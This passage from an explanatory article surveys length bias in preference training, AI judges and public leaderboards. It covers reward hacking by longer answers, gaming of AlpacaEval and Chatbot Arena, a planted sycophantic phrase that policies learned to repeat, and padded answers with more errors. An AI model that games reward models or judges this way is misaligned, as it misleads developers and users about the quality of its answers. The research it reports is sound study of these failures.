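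The team also trained a policy on the small model alone, nearly repeating the length-only experiment. That policy wrote 684 tokens on average and scored well with the LLaMA-based reward models. But with a reward model built on a different base, GPT-J, it scored 0.148, below even the supervised model's 0.191, while ordinary PPO scored 0.241. The comparison is loose, since the small model did not measure length alone and set no target length. Still, it suggests that the success of length-only training depended on increasing length only moderately.

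A side experiment on Reddit summaries supports this. The summaries averaged 51 tokens with the usual KL penalty and 220 without it, and GPT-4 preferred the shorter ones 58% of the time.

### Larger and newer models

Later work confirms parts of the pattern, but the link between reward and length looks weaker in newer reward models and is sometimes reversed.

The first evidence that model size affects length bias came from Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters with DPO on Reddit summaries and measured how well an answer's length alone predicted how much training had raised its probability. Length was a far better predictor in the smallest model than in the two larger ones. Dependence on length was also stronger when the KL penalty allowed the policy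 to change less. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on the simplest feature available. All three models were small, so the trend may not continue at the scale of commercial assistants. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises related work in which larger reward models produced better results under heavy optimisation, while the policy's size made little difference across the two sizes tested. That work studied reward hacking in general and did not examine length separately.

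By 2026 developers of reward models had begun removing the preference for verbosity from their training data. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models with up to 8 billion parameters. They wrote concise correct answers to school mathematics problems, incorrect answers of similar length, and correct answers padded from about 171 words to 477. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance at picking the concise correct answers over the wrong ones, but it often scored the padded correct answers above the wrong ones. Several newer models erred the other way, sometimes scoring a short wrong answer above a long correct one. On a general benchmark, the older model's scores correlated with length at 0.611, compared with 0.267 for Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the strongest public reward models.

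*PIKA* (2025) reports a similarly mild correlation of 0.31 between reward and length, across 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The reward model scored the longest candidate highest in 30.8% of cases, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

None of these studies repeated the length-only training on a larger model, but they suggest that the extreme correlations reported in 2023 came partly from small, noisy datasets and reward models that learned little from them.

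Longer answers can also come from rewards that are meant to measure content. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and scientific questions, with a language model checking each answer against a list of criteria. According to *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), about 90% of the weight in those lists went to criteria that reward an answer for containing a particular statement. An extra paragraph may meet another of these criteria and rarely lowers the score. Answers became longer and contained more claims. Judges using the criteria preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but judges without them preferred the original model on 78.4%. The judges without the criteria also rated the trained model's answers lower for factual correctness and conciseness. Mahmoud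 and colleagues describe their evidence for the link to length as correlational.

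## Length in AI judges and public leaderboards

A developer who trains several versions of a model will often release the one that does best in comparisons. If those comparisons favour long answers, long answers gain an advantage twice, once when the reward model scores the policy's answers and again when the developer picks a version. Two widely used comparisons of chat assistants favoured long answers: AlpacaEval, in which an AI judge picks the better of two answers, and Chatbot Arena, in which members of the public do. Both have since added statistical corrections for length.

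### GPT-4 as a judge

In *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023), Saito, Wataoka and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4 comparison cost about 5 cents, against 75 cents for a person who spends three minutes on it at $15 an hour. They wanted to know whether GPT-4 would make the same choices as a person.

They began with creative writing. A small model, Vicuna-7B, wrote 100 answers to each of three prompts, such as a travel blog post about Hawaii. GPT-4 judged each pair twice with the order swapped, and the researchers counted a draw unless it picked the same answer both times. When one answer was much longer than the other, GPT-4 almost always chose it. The longer posts may simply have been better, so the researchers turned to Anthropic's public set of human comparisons and checked how often GPT-4 disagreed with the human rater:

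verbosity bias = P(judge disagrees, given that the person chose the shorter answer) − P(judge disagrees, given that the person chose the longer answer)

A judge scores zero if it disagrees with people equally often whether they preferred the shorter or the longer answer. GPT-4 scored 0.328, so its rate of disagreement was about 33 percentage points higher when the person had preferred the shorter answer. GPT-3.5 scored 0.428.

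The measure probably overstates the bias, because humans make mistakes too and this dataset has only one human choice per pair. Suppose the longer answer is better in 60 of 100 pairs, and the rater picks the better answer three times out of four. The rater would choose the shorter answer in 45 pairs (15 of them wrongly) and the longer answer in 55 (10 of them wrongly). A judge that was always right would disagree with 33% of the rater's choices of a shorter answer and 18% of the choices of a longer one. It would score 0.15, the difference between the two rates, without any bias. GPT-4's 0.328 is well above that, but the numbers in this example are invented, and nobody knows the raters' real error rate.

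Reward models also favored longer answers. Hu and colleagues, who attribute GPT-4's preference for long answers to the extra information in them, used ten public reward models to score ordinary, concise and detailed versions of GPT-4's answers to the same questions. All ten scored the detailed answers highest on average and the concise ones lowest. The mean score across the ten was 1.16 for concise answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 4.09 for detailed ones. Each reward model has its own scale, so the means are only a rough guide, but they suggest that shortening answers lowered scores more than adding detail raised them.

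Warranted or not, the preference creates a problem for developers. If the reward model used in training and the judge used in testing both favor long answers, training can make the model long-winded and the test will show only an improvement.

### AlpacaEval with and without length

AlpacaEval consists of 805 instructions. The model under test and a fixed baseline, a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, each answer all of them, and a judge that also runs on GPT-4 Turbo estimates the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. AlpacaEval originally did not correct for length because people had shown similar biases in the data its designers examined.

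That made the benchmark easy to game. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) asked the baseline model to answer in as much detail as possible, and its win rate against its own ordinary answers rose from 50% to 64.3%. When they asked it to be concise, the rate fell to 22.9%. The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1's win rate from 15.7% to 24.4%. Hu and colleagues had GPT-4 answer within set word limits and compared the results with ordinary answers averaging 364 words. Longer answers won more often, but only up to a point. The win rate rose from 21% for answers averaging 146 words to 71% at 708 words, then slipped to 67% at 913.

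Dubois and colleagues' correction estimates what the judge would have said had both answers been equally long. They fit a regression to the judge's decisions for each model m against the baseline b:

P(judge prefers m) = logistic( θ + φ · tanh(D / s) + ψ · γ )

The logistic function, e^z / (1 + e^z), turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. θ is the model's quality relative to the baseline. D is the difference in length between the two answers, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function keeps the scaled difference between −1 and 1, so that going from long to very long adds little. φ measures how much length helps this model, and the last term allows for some instructions being harder than others. After fitting the coefficients, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

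Suppose a model has θ = −0.5 and φ = 0.8, the instruction's difficulty term is zero, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. Since tanh(1) is about 0.76, length contributes 0.61. The total is 0.11, and the judge prefers the model's answer with a probability of 53%. Without the length term, the total is −0.5 and the probability is 38%, so the model's slight lead over the baseline came entirely from length.

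With the correction, the baseline model's detailed answers scored 51.6% and its concise ones 41.9%, a much narrower range than before. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were about 44% shorter than the baseline's, rose from 15.8% to 30.2% and climbed 20 places. A DPO-trained model based on Mistral, with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, dropped eight places. Openly available models that had been through preference training lost the most, which Dubois and colleagues consider consistent with those models having exploited the benchmark's length bias.

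Correcting AlpacaEval for length raised its rank correlation with Chatbot Arena across 38 models from 0.94 to 0.98, though the improvement was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). The Arena votes were not corrected, so they included whatever preference for length the voters had. The closer match suggests that the AI judge favoured length more than people did, as Saito and colleagues had found, but it doesn't show that the people judged correctly.

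Hu and colleagues think the correction goes too far. They had 25 people who work with language models compare GPT-4's ordinary answers with the concise ones, the detailed ones, and a set prompted to be detailed, relevant and logical. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which each version beat the ordinary answers.

| | Human raters | AI judge | AI judge, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
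| Concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 |
| Detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 |
| Detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 |

People liked the concise answers even less than the judge did, and the corrected scores are the furthest from the human ones in every row. This gap is partly intended, because the correction estimates which model would win at equal length, while the raters voted on answers of unequal length. Matching their votes would also mean reproducing any bias they have. The more serious weakness is that a concise answer that omits something important gets credit for a hypothetical longer version.

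Hu and colleagues prefer to compare each answer with a reference answer of similar length, which doesn't require an imaginary version of the answer. On that test, the AI judge came within about a point of the human raters. The researchers also tested a 70-billion-parameter model this way before and after DPO, which lengthened its answers from 184 words to 267. DPO raised the model's win rate by 8.3 points on ordinary AlpacaEval and by 7.0 points on the matched-length test, so most of the improvement remained when length was matched.

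### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks a favourite. A Bradley-Terry regression turns the votes into a ranking. By April 2025, people were evaluating billions of dollars of investment based on those scores, according to *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025).

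In August 2024 the group that ran the site introduced "style control", which it described in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). The method adds four terms to the regression, for length in tokens, headings, bold text and lists:

log-odds that a voter prefers A to B = s(A) − s(B) + g₁·d(length) + g₂·d(headings) + g₃·d(bold) + g₄·d(lists)

Here s is a model's score with style held constant, and d is the difference in length between the two answers divided by their combined length, then rescaled. Dividing by the combined length makes d larger for the same gap when the answers are short. Before rescaling, a 20-token gap gives 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens, and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens.

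The fitted weight for length was 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold. If the rescaling gives each difference a standard deviation of one, as is usual, a lead of one standard deviation in length raises a model's chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Leaving length out of the regression raised the weight for lists to 0.111. Much of the apparent preference for lists arose because answers containing them tend to be longer.

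The correction moved Grok-2-mini from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. The model in first place stayed there. LMSYS warned that the analysis was observational and said it hoped to run randomised trials. Like the regression on the Reddit summaries, the analysis can't separate the effect of length from the effect of the better content that may come with it.

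### The Llama 4 Maverick dispute

After Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, Arena users began asking about the version that had competed on the site. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operator, LMArena, said the model on the leaderboard, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", was a version Meta had customised "to optimize for human preference", and that Meta should have made this clearer. LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the downloadable version to the site and changed its policies.

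Around the same time, critics complained that companies could test models privately on the site and report only selected scores. This would strengthen any bias in the votes. If voters lean towards longer answers and a company keeps their favourite of ten variants, it will tend to keep one of the wordier ones, even if no one at the company considered length.

LMArena later extended its correction to tone and emoji. In *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, the experimental Maverick and Grok-3 fell in the ranking after this adjustment, and Claude 3.7 rose. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of the contests LMArena analysed. But length had by far the largest weight in the regression, at 0.238, about eight times that of a very positive tone. The number of emoji had a weight of almost zero (−0.004), so emoji seem to have given no advantage of their own once the regression included length, formatting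 and tone.

### What the leaderboard does in 2026

The site, now called Arena, still uses style control. An August 2025 entry in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) says that the ranking of search assistants would default to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model while the team studied style effects specific to search, which implies that other rankings used the correction by default. In mid-2026 a user complained, in *Text style control is out of sync*, that the published data for the style-controlled text ranking lacked a recent Gemini model, and a member of the Arena team updated the data by hand. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, adopted a similar approach for its rival leaderboard, which adjusts for length, formatting and how long an answer takes to load, according to its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025).

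In May 2026 Arena added terms to correct for two more biases in votes from a new kind of contest, which begins in the middle of an ordinary chat. Voters favoured the answer on the left, and they favoured models from the same company as the model they had been talking to.

Arena has also begun to rank models by things other than votes. Since June 2026, a separate leaderboard for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, has used signals such as whether people download the resulting files or have to retry. In July, Arena added a ranking that includes factual accuracy, according to its *Product Changelog* (2026). Later that month it added automated scores from a reward model trained on millions of its users' votes. Unless that training corrects for style, the reward model can pick up the voters' preference for length, as reward models did in Singhal and colleagues' 2023 experiments.

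### Does correction remove the incentive?

A developer who cares only about the corrected ranking has much less incentive to produce long answers, but some incentive remained on AlpacaEval. After length control, asking Claude 2.1 for as much detail as possible still raised its score from 25.3% to 30.3%, and the same request raised the June 2023 GPT-4's score by 3.6 points. These gains are about half as large as those without length control. Some of the remaining gain may be real improvement, since a more detailed answer can be better.

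A length correction can also create new ways to cheat. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except where an answer was much better than the baseline's and about as long. The uncorrected win rate of these answers was 3.7%, but a naive version of the length control raised it to 25.9%, because the regression attributed the losses to shortness. They then added a constraint on φ that reduced the figure to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected rate.

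Length control and style control leave a bigger gap in training, because they adjust the ranking after the judge or the public has chosen and don't change the choices. Hu and colleagues examined 14 public preference datasets, including one of Arena votes, and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. A developer who trains on such data without correcting it still rewards length, even if a leaderboard later adjusts for it. Researchers have trained models on Arena votes, including in a 2024 experiment on whether preference training makes wrong answers more convincing.

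*From Lists to Emojis*, presented at ACL in 2025, found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all favoured particular formats, including lists, links, bold text and emoji. It also found that less than 1% of biased data was enough to give a reward model a significant format bias. In a collection the size of WebGPT's 19,600 comparisons, that would be fewer than 200 pairs, which a company could easily miss. A leaderboard's correction would catch the resulting bias only if its regression already included that format.

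So the corrections address the incentive toward length when models are selected, but only the symptom when they are trained. They also don't make anyone better at spotting errors. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers containing factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. It also tested scoring accuracy and other qualities separately instead of asking for one overall verdict. This made AI judges noticeably better at assessing accuracy, but crowdworkers' evaluations did not improve significantly.

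## Attempts to remove length from the reward

Since 2024 several groups have tried to remove length bias during training, which leaderboard corrections don't affect. Singhal and colleagues had mixed results in 2023 from balancing the data and deducting points for long answers, so most later methods try to estimate how much of a score comes from length and remove only that part.

### One score for length and one for the rest

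A reward model is usually a language model with an extra final layer that turns its internal representation of an answer into a score. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, gave theirs two such layers, one for a quality score Q and one for a length score L. They trained the sum of the two to predict people's choices with the usual Bradley-Terry formula, and added a second term to the error that training minimises:

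length loss = | ρ(Q, length) | − ρ(L, length)

Here ρ is the correlation between two quantities. The loss reaches its minimum of −1 when Q is uncorrelated with length and L is perfectly correlated with it. A third term pushes the two layers to rely on different features of the answer. After training the reward model, the researchers discarded L and trained the policy on Q alone.

They used Vicuna-7B and 22,065 human comparisons from OpenAssistant, a public collection of assistant-style conversations. On held-out comparisons, Q had a correlation of −0.03 with length and predicted people's choices 69.2% of the time, compared with 70.1% for an ordinary reward model.

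Some of the preference for length remained. When people had chosen the shorter answer, the new model gave it the higher score only 45.4% of the time, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary model and the 50% expected by chance. One possible reason is that training calculates the correlation over a batch of answers to different questions. That correlation can be zero for the batch even if the longer of two answers to the same question still tends to score higher.

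Chen and colleagues trained many policies with different settings and used GPT-4 to compare them at the same average answer length. At 210 tokens and above, the best policies trained on Q beat the best ones trained on an ordinary reward model, even when a length penalty was added to the ordinary reward. Training on Q therefore improved the ratings of answers at a given length, but it didn't make answers much shorter. The starting model's answers averaged 220 tokens, and those of several reported policies averaged 230 to 260.

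Eight college students also compared answers of matched length and preferred those from the new method, by a margin that grew with length. Their guidelines listed the user's intent, clarity, relevance and brevity, but not factual correctness.

### Adding length to the DPO formula

DPO has no separate reward model to split in two. It does have an implicit one, because it treats the change in an answer's probability during training as the answer's score:

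score(y) = β · log( π(y|x) / πref(y|x) )

The policy is π, the model it started from is πref, and β sets how strongly training holds the two together. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a reward with α points deducted per token and worked out what DPO's formula would then have to be. For a chosen answer w and a rejected answer l, it becomes:

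P(w preferred to l) = logistic( score(w) − score(l) + α · (length(w) − length(l)) )

The last term accounts for people's preference for length so that the policy doesn't have to learn it. With α at 0.01, one of the values used in the paper, the term contributes 0.6 when the chosen answer is 60 tokens longer than the rejected one. Before the policy has learned anything, the formula gives that choice a probability of 65%. If the chosen answer is 60 tokens shorter, the probability is only 35% and the pair gets about 1.8 times as much weight in training, so the policy learns most from pairs in which people chose the shorter answer.

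Park and colleagues trained Pythia, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, on Anthropic's comparisons and on the Reddit summaries. The length imbalance in the data was small. In Anthropic's set, the chosen answers averaged 79.6 tokens and the rejected ones 75.7, yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as either.

The researchers traced this to answers unlike those in the data. The implicit score had little or no correlation with length on the original answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the score on the policy's own, longer answers. Checking a reward model on a fixed set of human comparisons can therefore miss a length bias that appears once the policy starts writing longer text. Chen and colleagues' correlation of −0.03 came from that kind of check.

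With the length term, answers were only slightly longer than the supervised model's. At the same β, GPT-4's verdicts did not change significantly, which is encouraging because GPT-4 tends to favour longer text. The researchers also compared policies whose answers were equally long, matching length-corrected policies with a weak β against ordinary ones with a strong β. The corrected policies' win rates were higher by close to 20% on Anthropic's data and 15% on the summaries.

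Ordinary DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of a pass through the data, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the supervised model's. DPO with the length term kept improving over two passes and finished ahead, with answers about half as long as ordinary DPO's. Park and colleagues suspect that models trained with ordinary DPO quickly learn to write at length and then fail to learn subtler qualities. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which changes the DPO formula in a different way, reports output 10% to 40% shorter with better performance, especially in reasoning.

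### A bias that levels off

A fixed deduction per token is based on the assumption that each extra token adds the same undeserved amount to the reward. Zhao and colleagues tested that assumption by training a small network to predict a reward model's score from the length of the answer alone. The fitted curve rose almost in a straight line up to about 100 tokens, then flattened and in some cases dipped. On such a curve, a per-token deduction large enough to cancel the bias in an 80-token answer would take far too much from a 400-token one.

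Their method doesn't simply subtract the curve. It trains the reward model further, with a penalty for any correlation between its scores and the scores predicted from length:

loss = preference error + | ρ(score, score predicted from length) |

Training alternates every eight steps between the reward model and the small network, so the network can pick up whatever bias remains. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 65.7% on pairs where people chose the shorter answer, and fell from 80.7% to 73.6% on pairs where they chose the longer one.

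Zhao and colleagues then relabeled 8,000 pairs of answers with several reward models and trained policies on the new labels with DPO. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with the supervised model's on AlpacaEval. The table gives the average answer length in tokens and the win rate before and after AlpacaEval's correction for length.

| Reward model | Qwen2.5-7B: tokens | Win rate | Corrected | Gemma2-9B: tokens | Win rate | Corrected |
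|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 254 | 61.7% | 58.6% | 267 | 59.8% | 57.4% |
| Length penalty | 227 | 62.9% | 57.7% | 250 | 60.0% | 57.8% |
| Two outputs (ODIN) | 244 | 63.2% | 58.9% | 214 | 61.2% | 58.0% |
| Bias fitting | 174 | 67.3% | 62.2% | 189 | 61.6% | 59.5% |

The Qwen result is the most convincing. Answers became 31% shorter and still won more often before any correction, even though the judge usually favors longer answers. On Gemma, answers became 29% shorter, but the win rate rose by less than two points, which could be chance.

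### Rewriting answers to isolate length

Kim, Oh and Lee (2025), in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens*, had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers to create training pairs in which length and content vary separately. They started with 50,000 pairs from a large public collection, choosing pairs where the longer answer had been preferred. Some rewrites kept the meaning and changed the length by adding or cutting filler and repetition. Others kept the length and changed the content, for example by removing details or substituting different information.

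Kim and colleagues tested whether a reward model's preference for the longer of two answers depended on length. They used GPT-4o-mini to write condensed versions of the longer answer, matching the shorter answer's length without changing the meaning. They counted a pair as length-biased when the reward model preferred the shorter answer to more than half of the condensed versions, which happened in 47% of pairs. The figure would probably be lower in the full collection, since they had selected pairs in which the longer answer was preferred.

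They then trained the reward model to prefer B to the condensed A, and to prefer A to a version of equal length with worse content. This gave about 412,000 comparisons. No person judged the new pairs. The reward model being corrected supplied the preference for B over the condensed A, on the assumption that its choices reflect content when lengths are equal. An automatic classifier checked whether the rewrites had kept the meaning.

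After this correction, the policy, based on OpenLLaMA-3B, wrote answers with an average length of 1,118, down from 2,048, probably counted in characters. Its win rate against Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval rose from 28.5% to 32.6%, and its length-corrected win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%.

However, the reward model behind these gains was weak. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, its average accuracy was 50.6%, barely above chance, compared with 48.6% for the uncorrected model. On Chatbot Arena pairs where people had preferred a much shorter answer, the correction raised accuracy from 24.9% to 49.3%. On these tests, it largely removed a strong preference for length, but the model still could not reliably recognise the better answer.

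Kim and colleagues also trained a policy with their own version of Chen and colleagues' two-output method. Its answers averaged 1,026, about as short as those from the rewriting method, but it won only 11.3% of comparisons, against 25.7% for the supervised model. The correction overshot, reducing quality as well as length. The small base model and the competing group's implementation may be more to blame than the method itself, since Chen and colleagues saw nothing similar at 7 billion parameters. But some of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested also favoured short answers too much.

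Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, avoided artificial answers. They sorted real ones into groups by length and penalised the reward model when the spread of scores differed between groups:

loss = preference error + λ · sum over pairs of groups of MMD(scores in group m, scores in group n)

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures how different two distributions are, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The MMD penalty is stricter than requiring zero correlation, which rules out only a straight-line trend. With Llama-3 8B, policies trained with the MMD penalty did better at comparable lengths than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty. Wang and colleagues show this in plots but give no single figure for the change. Like bias fitting, the MMD penalty would remove any fair preference for length.

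### Stating the length in the request

A request doesn't always make clear how long the answer should be. "Give me information about Coco Gauff" could call for a few sentences or several pages, as Yuan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*. They added a word limit to the request and trained models to obey it.

If a 100-word answer beat a 60-word one, the method makes two copies of the pair and adds a length limit to the request in each. In the first, the limit is 110 words, which both answers meet, so the longer one still wins. In the second, the limit falls between the two lengths, say at 80 words, so the longer answer breaks it and loses. The researchers made 5,954 such pairs from 3,200 OpenAssistant examples and used both the original examples and the new pairs to train Llama 2 and Llama 3 models with DPO.

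Leading models of the time often exceeded length limits. When the researchers set each limit at the length of the shortest answer from three strong models, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded it in 49% of cases, Claude 3 Opus in 37% and Llama-3-70B-Instruct in 10%. The newly trained models exceeded the limits less often and won more comparisons, in which an answer over the limit lost automatically and an AI judge decided the rest.

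This method doesn't help readers who set no limit. Asked for help with handwriting, a trained Llama-3-8B model answered in 12 words under a limit of 20, 31 under a limit of 40 and 70 under a limit of 80, but wrote 456 words without a limit. Readers also have to know in advance how much explanation they will need, which is difficult when they don't understand the subject.

### Errors, tone and other features

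Park, Zhao, Kim, Yuan and their colleagues used AI judges to score quality. The main human evidence is the preferences of eight students in Chen and colleagues' work. None of these experiments planted mistakes in answers and counted how many of them readers caught, so we don't know whether the shorter answers were easier to check. Separate experiments have tested rewarding answers for being easy to check.

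A policy that can no longer raise its reward by writing longer answers can still raise it through other features that raters like. Wang and colleagues tested one such feature by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of 80% of the preferred answers in a small dataset. A policy trained with an ordinary reward model then used the phrase in all 50 sampled answers for 93% of test questions. A penalty aimed at the phrase cut that figure to 20%. A length penalty would probably not have removed the phrase, since four words add little to an answer's length.

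Such corrections can also reduce accuracy. In another of their experiments, models classified film reviews as positive or negative. The stricter version of the penalty reduced a spurious link between music and praise from 13.5 to 2.9 on their bias measure, but accuracy on reviews that mentioned music fell from 74% to 56%.

It is harder to establish whether removing length pushes a policy towards other surface features, because these studies did not track tone or formatting before and after the correction. Park and colleagues caution that their method needs an explicit penalty and may not stop a policy from exploiting features other than length. Their results give some evidence that the policy does change in other ways. When corrected and ordinary policies wrote equally long answers, the corrected policies had moved further from the starting model, and GPT-4 preferred their answers. The extra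 changes may have been better content, or they may have been formatting and a confident tone, which AI judges also tend to like. To tell which, the study would have had to compare the accuracy, tone and formatting of the two sets of answers, but it compared only length, win rate and distance from the starting model.

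## How long current assistants' answers are, and whether length signals uncertainty

Companies rarely disclose whether they correct for length in training, so outsiders have to judge commercial assistants by their answers. People who rely on these assistants have reason to care how much unneeded text the answers contain and whether padded answers tend to have more mistakes.

### When a few words would do

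*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* introduced YapBench, a benchmark that measures unneeded text, in January 2026. Each of its 304 English prompts needs only a very short answer. Sixty are too vague to act on, such as "help", a row of smileys or the number 42, and a good reply briefly asks what the user wants or acknowledges the message. Another 126 ask for a single fact, and 118 ask for one line of code or one command.

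For each prompt the researchers wrote a baseline, the shortest answer they still judged correct, clear and sufficient. For "Who wrote 1984?" it is "George Orwell", which has 13 characters. They rewrote or dropped prompts if they kept disagreeing about the baseline. They then counted how many characters each answer ran beyond it:

score = max(0, length of answer − length of baseline)

index = (median score on vague inputs + median score on facts + median score on code) / 3

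A model that takes 147 characters to give the freezing point of water in Celsius, where "0" would do, scores 146, the number of extra characters. Formatting symbols and hidden reasoning don't count.

GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from 2023, came first among 76 entries with an index of 22.7, about half that of the runner-up, Kimi K2. The table shows the index and the three medians, in characters beyond the baseline, for some of the other models.

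| | Index | Vague inputs | Facts | One-line code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 252.5 | 78.5 | 63 | 616 |
| GPT-4o | 167.2 | 57.5 | 48.5 | 395.5 |
| GPT-5 | 100.7 | 272.5 | 8.5 | 21 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 97.0 | 217.5 | 50.5 | 23 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 285.0 | 283.5 | 130 | 441.5 |
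| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 539.8 | 391 | 195.5 | 1,033 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 226.0 | 334.5 | 86.5 | 257 |
| GLM-4.5 (last place) | 1,427 | 1,199.5 | 985.5 | 2,096 |

The published ranking covers models released up to the end of 2025, so it doesn't show how assistants released in 2026 behave. Among the 57 models with a known release date, newer ones tended to be slightly wordier, with a correlation of 0.21. Release date accounts for about 4% of the variation in wordiness, and a correlation that weak among 57 models could be chance.

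OpenAI's models don't follow a steady trend either. Their index rose until GPT-4 Turbo and has mostly fallen since, chiefly because the newer models stopped adding explanations to one-line commands. But they became wordier on vague inputs, where GPT-5 typically wrote about 270 characters too many, compared with fewer than 60 for GPT-4o. Google's Gemini 3 Flash, given only the number 42, wrote about Douglas Adams, the element molybdenum, the angle of rainbows and the baseball player Jackie Robinson before asking whether the user had a question in mind.

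### What the ranking can say about training

The researchers think the differences come from post-training, the stage after a model's initial training that includes preference training. They did not test this, but it is plausible. GLM, a Chinese model, went from an index of 1,427 in version 4.5 to 66 in version 4.7, and general ability is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Developers seem able to change answer length from one version to the next.

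The ranking doesn't show whether raters' preference for long answers made any particular model wordy. GPT-3.5 Turbo belongs to the model family behind the original ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained on human preferences, so preference training doesn't always produce long answers to simple prompts. The same family was verbose on harder prompts, such as Kabir and colleagues' programming questions. A model that gives short answers may have had different raters, a length correction, or examples of brief answers to imitate, and companies don't publish enough to show which. A proper test would be to run the same prompts on one model before and after its preference training.

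YapBench also doesn't check whether answers are correct, since its prompts are easy. One answer printed in the paper suggests that it should. When asked for the smallest planet in the solar system, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast correctly named Mercury and gave its diameter as 4,879 km. It then added that Pluto, at 2,377 km in diameter, is larger than Mercury. This was the answer's only false statement about size, and the user had not asked about Pluto.

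An assistant that answers simple factual questions briefly can still give long answers to open questions. GPT-5 had the shortest answers in YapBench's fact category. In Kim and Kim's test, which asked for one kind of explanation out of several, its answers were the third longest among ten models working without documents.

### What OpenAI has said and done about length

When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT in November 2022, it listed excessive verbosity among the model's limitations. It attributed the verbosity partly to trainers, who "prefer longer answers that look more comprehensive", and partly to over-optimisation, or training too hard against the reward model. This explanation is useful evidence because OpenAI held the comparison data, but the announcement gave no figures for how often trainers chose the longer answer or how much the model's answers grew as a result.

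Three years later, OpenAI let developers set GPT-5's verbosity to low, medium or high, with medium as the default (*Introducing GPT‑5 for developers*, 2025). Explicit instructions take precedence, so a request for a five-paragraph essay should produce five paragraphs at any level, though their length may vary with the setting.

OpenAI illustrated the setting with three answers to "Why is the sky blue?", of about 87, 95 and 267 words. The longest also covers polarised sunglasses and the colour of the sky on Mars. Even the shortest explains why sunsets are red, which wasn't part of the question.

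OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools*, a guide for developers, recommends the high verbosity setting for audits, teaching and handing work over. This is debatable for audits. Extra text helps an auditor if it supplies the evidence for a claim, such as the source of a figure or the result of a test, but if it adds further claims, the auditor has more to check in the same time. The setting controls how much the model writes, so the developer still has to specify which kind of detail the auditor needs. Because the developer chooses the setting, the person reading the answer may not know it exists.

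### Writing more when unsure

Raters' preferences are one source of long answers. *Verbosity ≠ Veracity* (Zhang, Das and Zhang, 2024) investigates another, verbosity compensation, in which a model told to be concise still writes an answer that could be shortened without losing meaning. The paper compares this to the way people hesitate when they are unsure.

Zhang and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on five sets of 410 to 500 questions each. The sets covered research papers, collections of long documents, whole books and film scripts, a fact buried in the middle of 30 documents, and exam topics, where the multiple-choice options were shown only as hints. Every reference answer was at most three words long, and the models were told to use a single phrase if possible, so the researchers could count any answer longer than three tokens as verbose.

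All 14 models gave verbose answers on all five sets. The share of verbose answers ranged from about 14% for Llama 3 70B to more than half for Mistral-7B. GPT-4o averaged 29%. The 50% given for "GPT-4" in the paper's abstract is GPT-4o's rate on the books and film scripts alone.

To compare accuracy, the researchers used recall, the share of the reference answer's words that appear in the model's answer:

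gap = average recall of concise answers − average recall of verbose answers

Verbose answers had lower recall than concise ones, by an average of 12 points across all models and question sets. The gap was largest for questions about research papers, where recall was 63% for concise answers and 42% for verbose ones. Verbose answers did worse in 63 of the 70 combinations of model and question set. If anything, recall favors long answers, because extra words can add a match but never remove one. The gap was not consistently smaller for stronger models, and GPT-4o's was above average at 15.5 points.

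The gap also appeared when the researchers let two models reason step by step, with a limit of ten tokens per step. Recall was 11 to 25 points lower for answers in which any step exceeded the limit.
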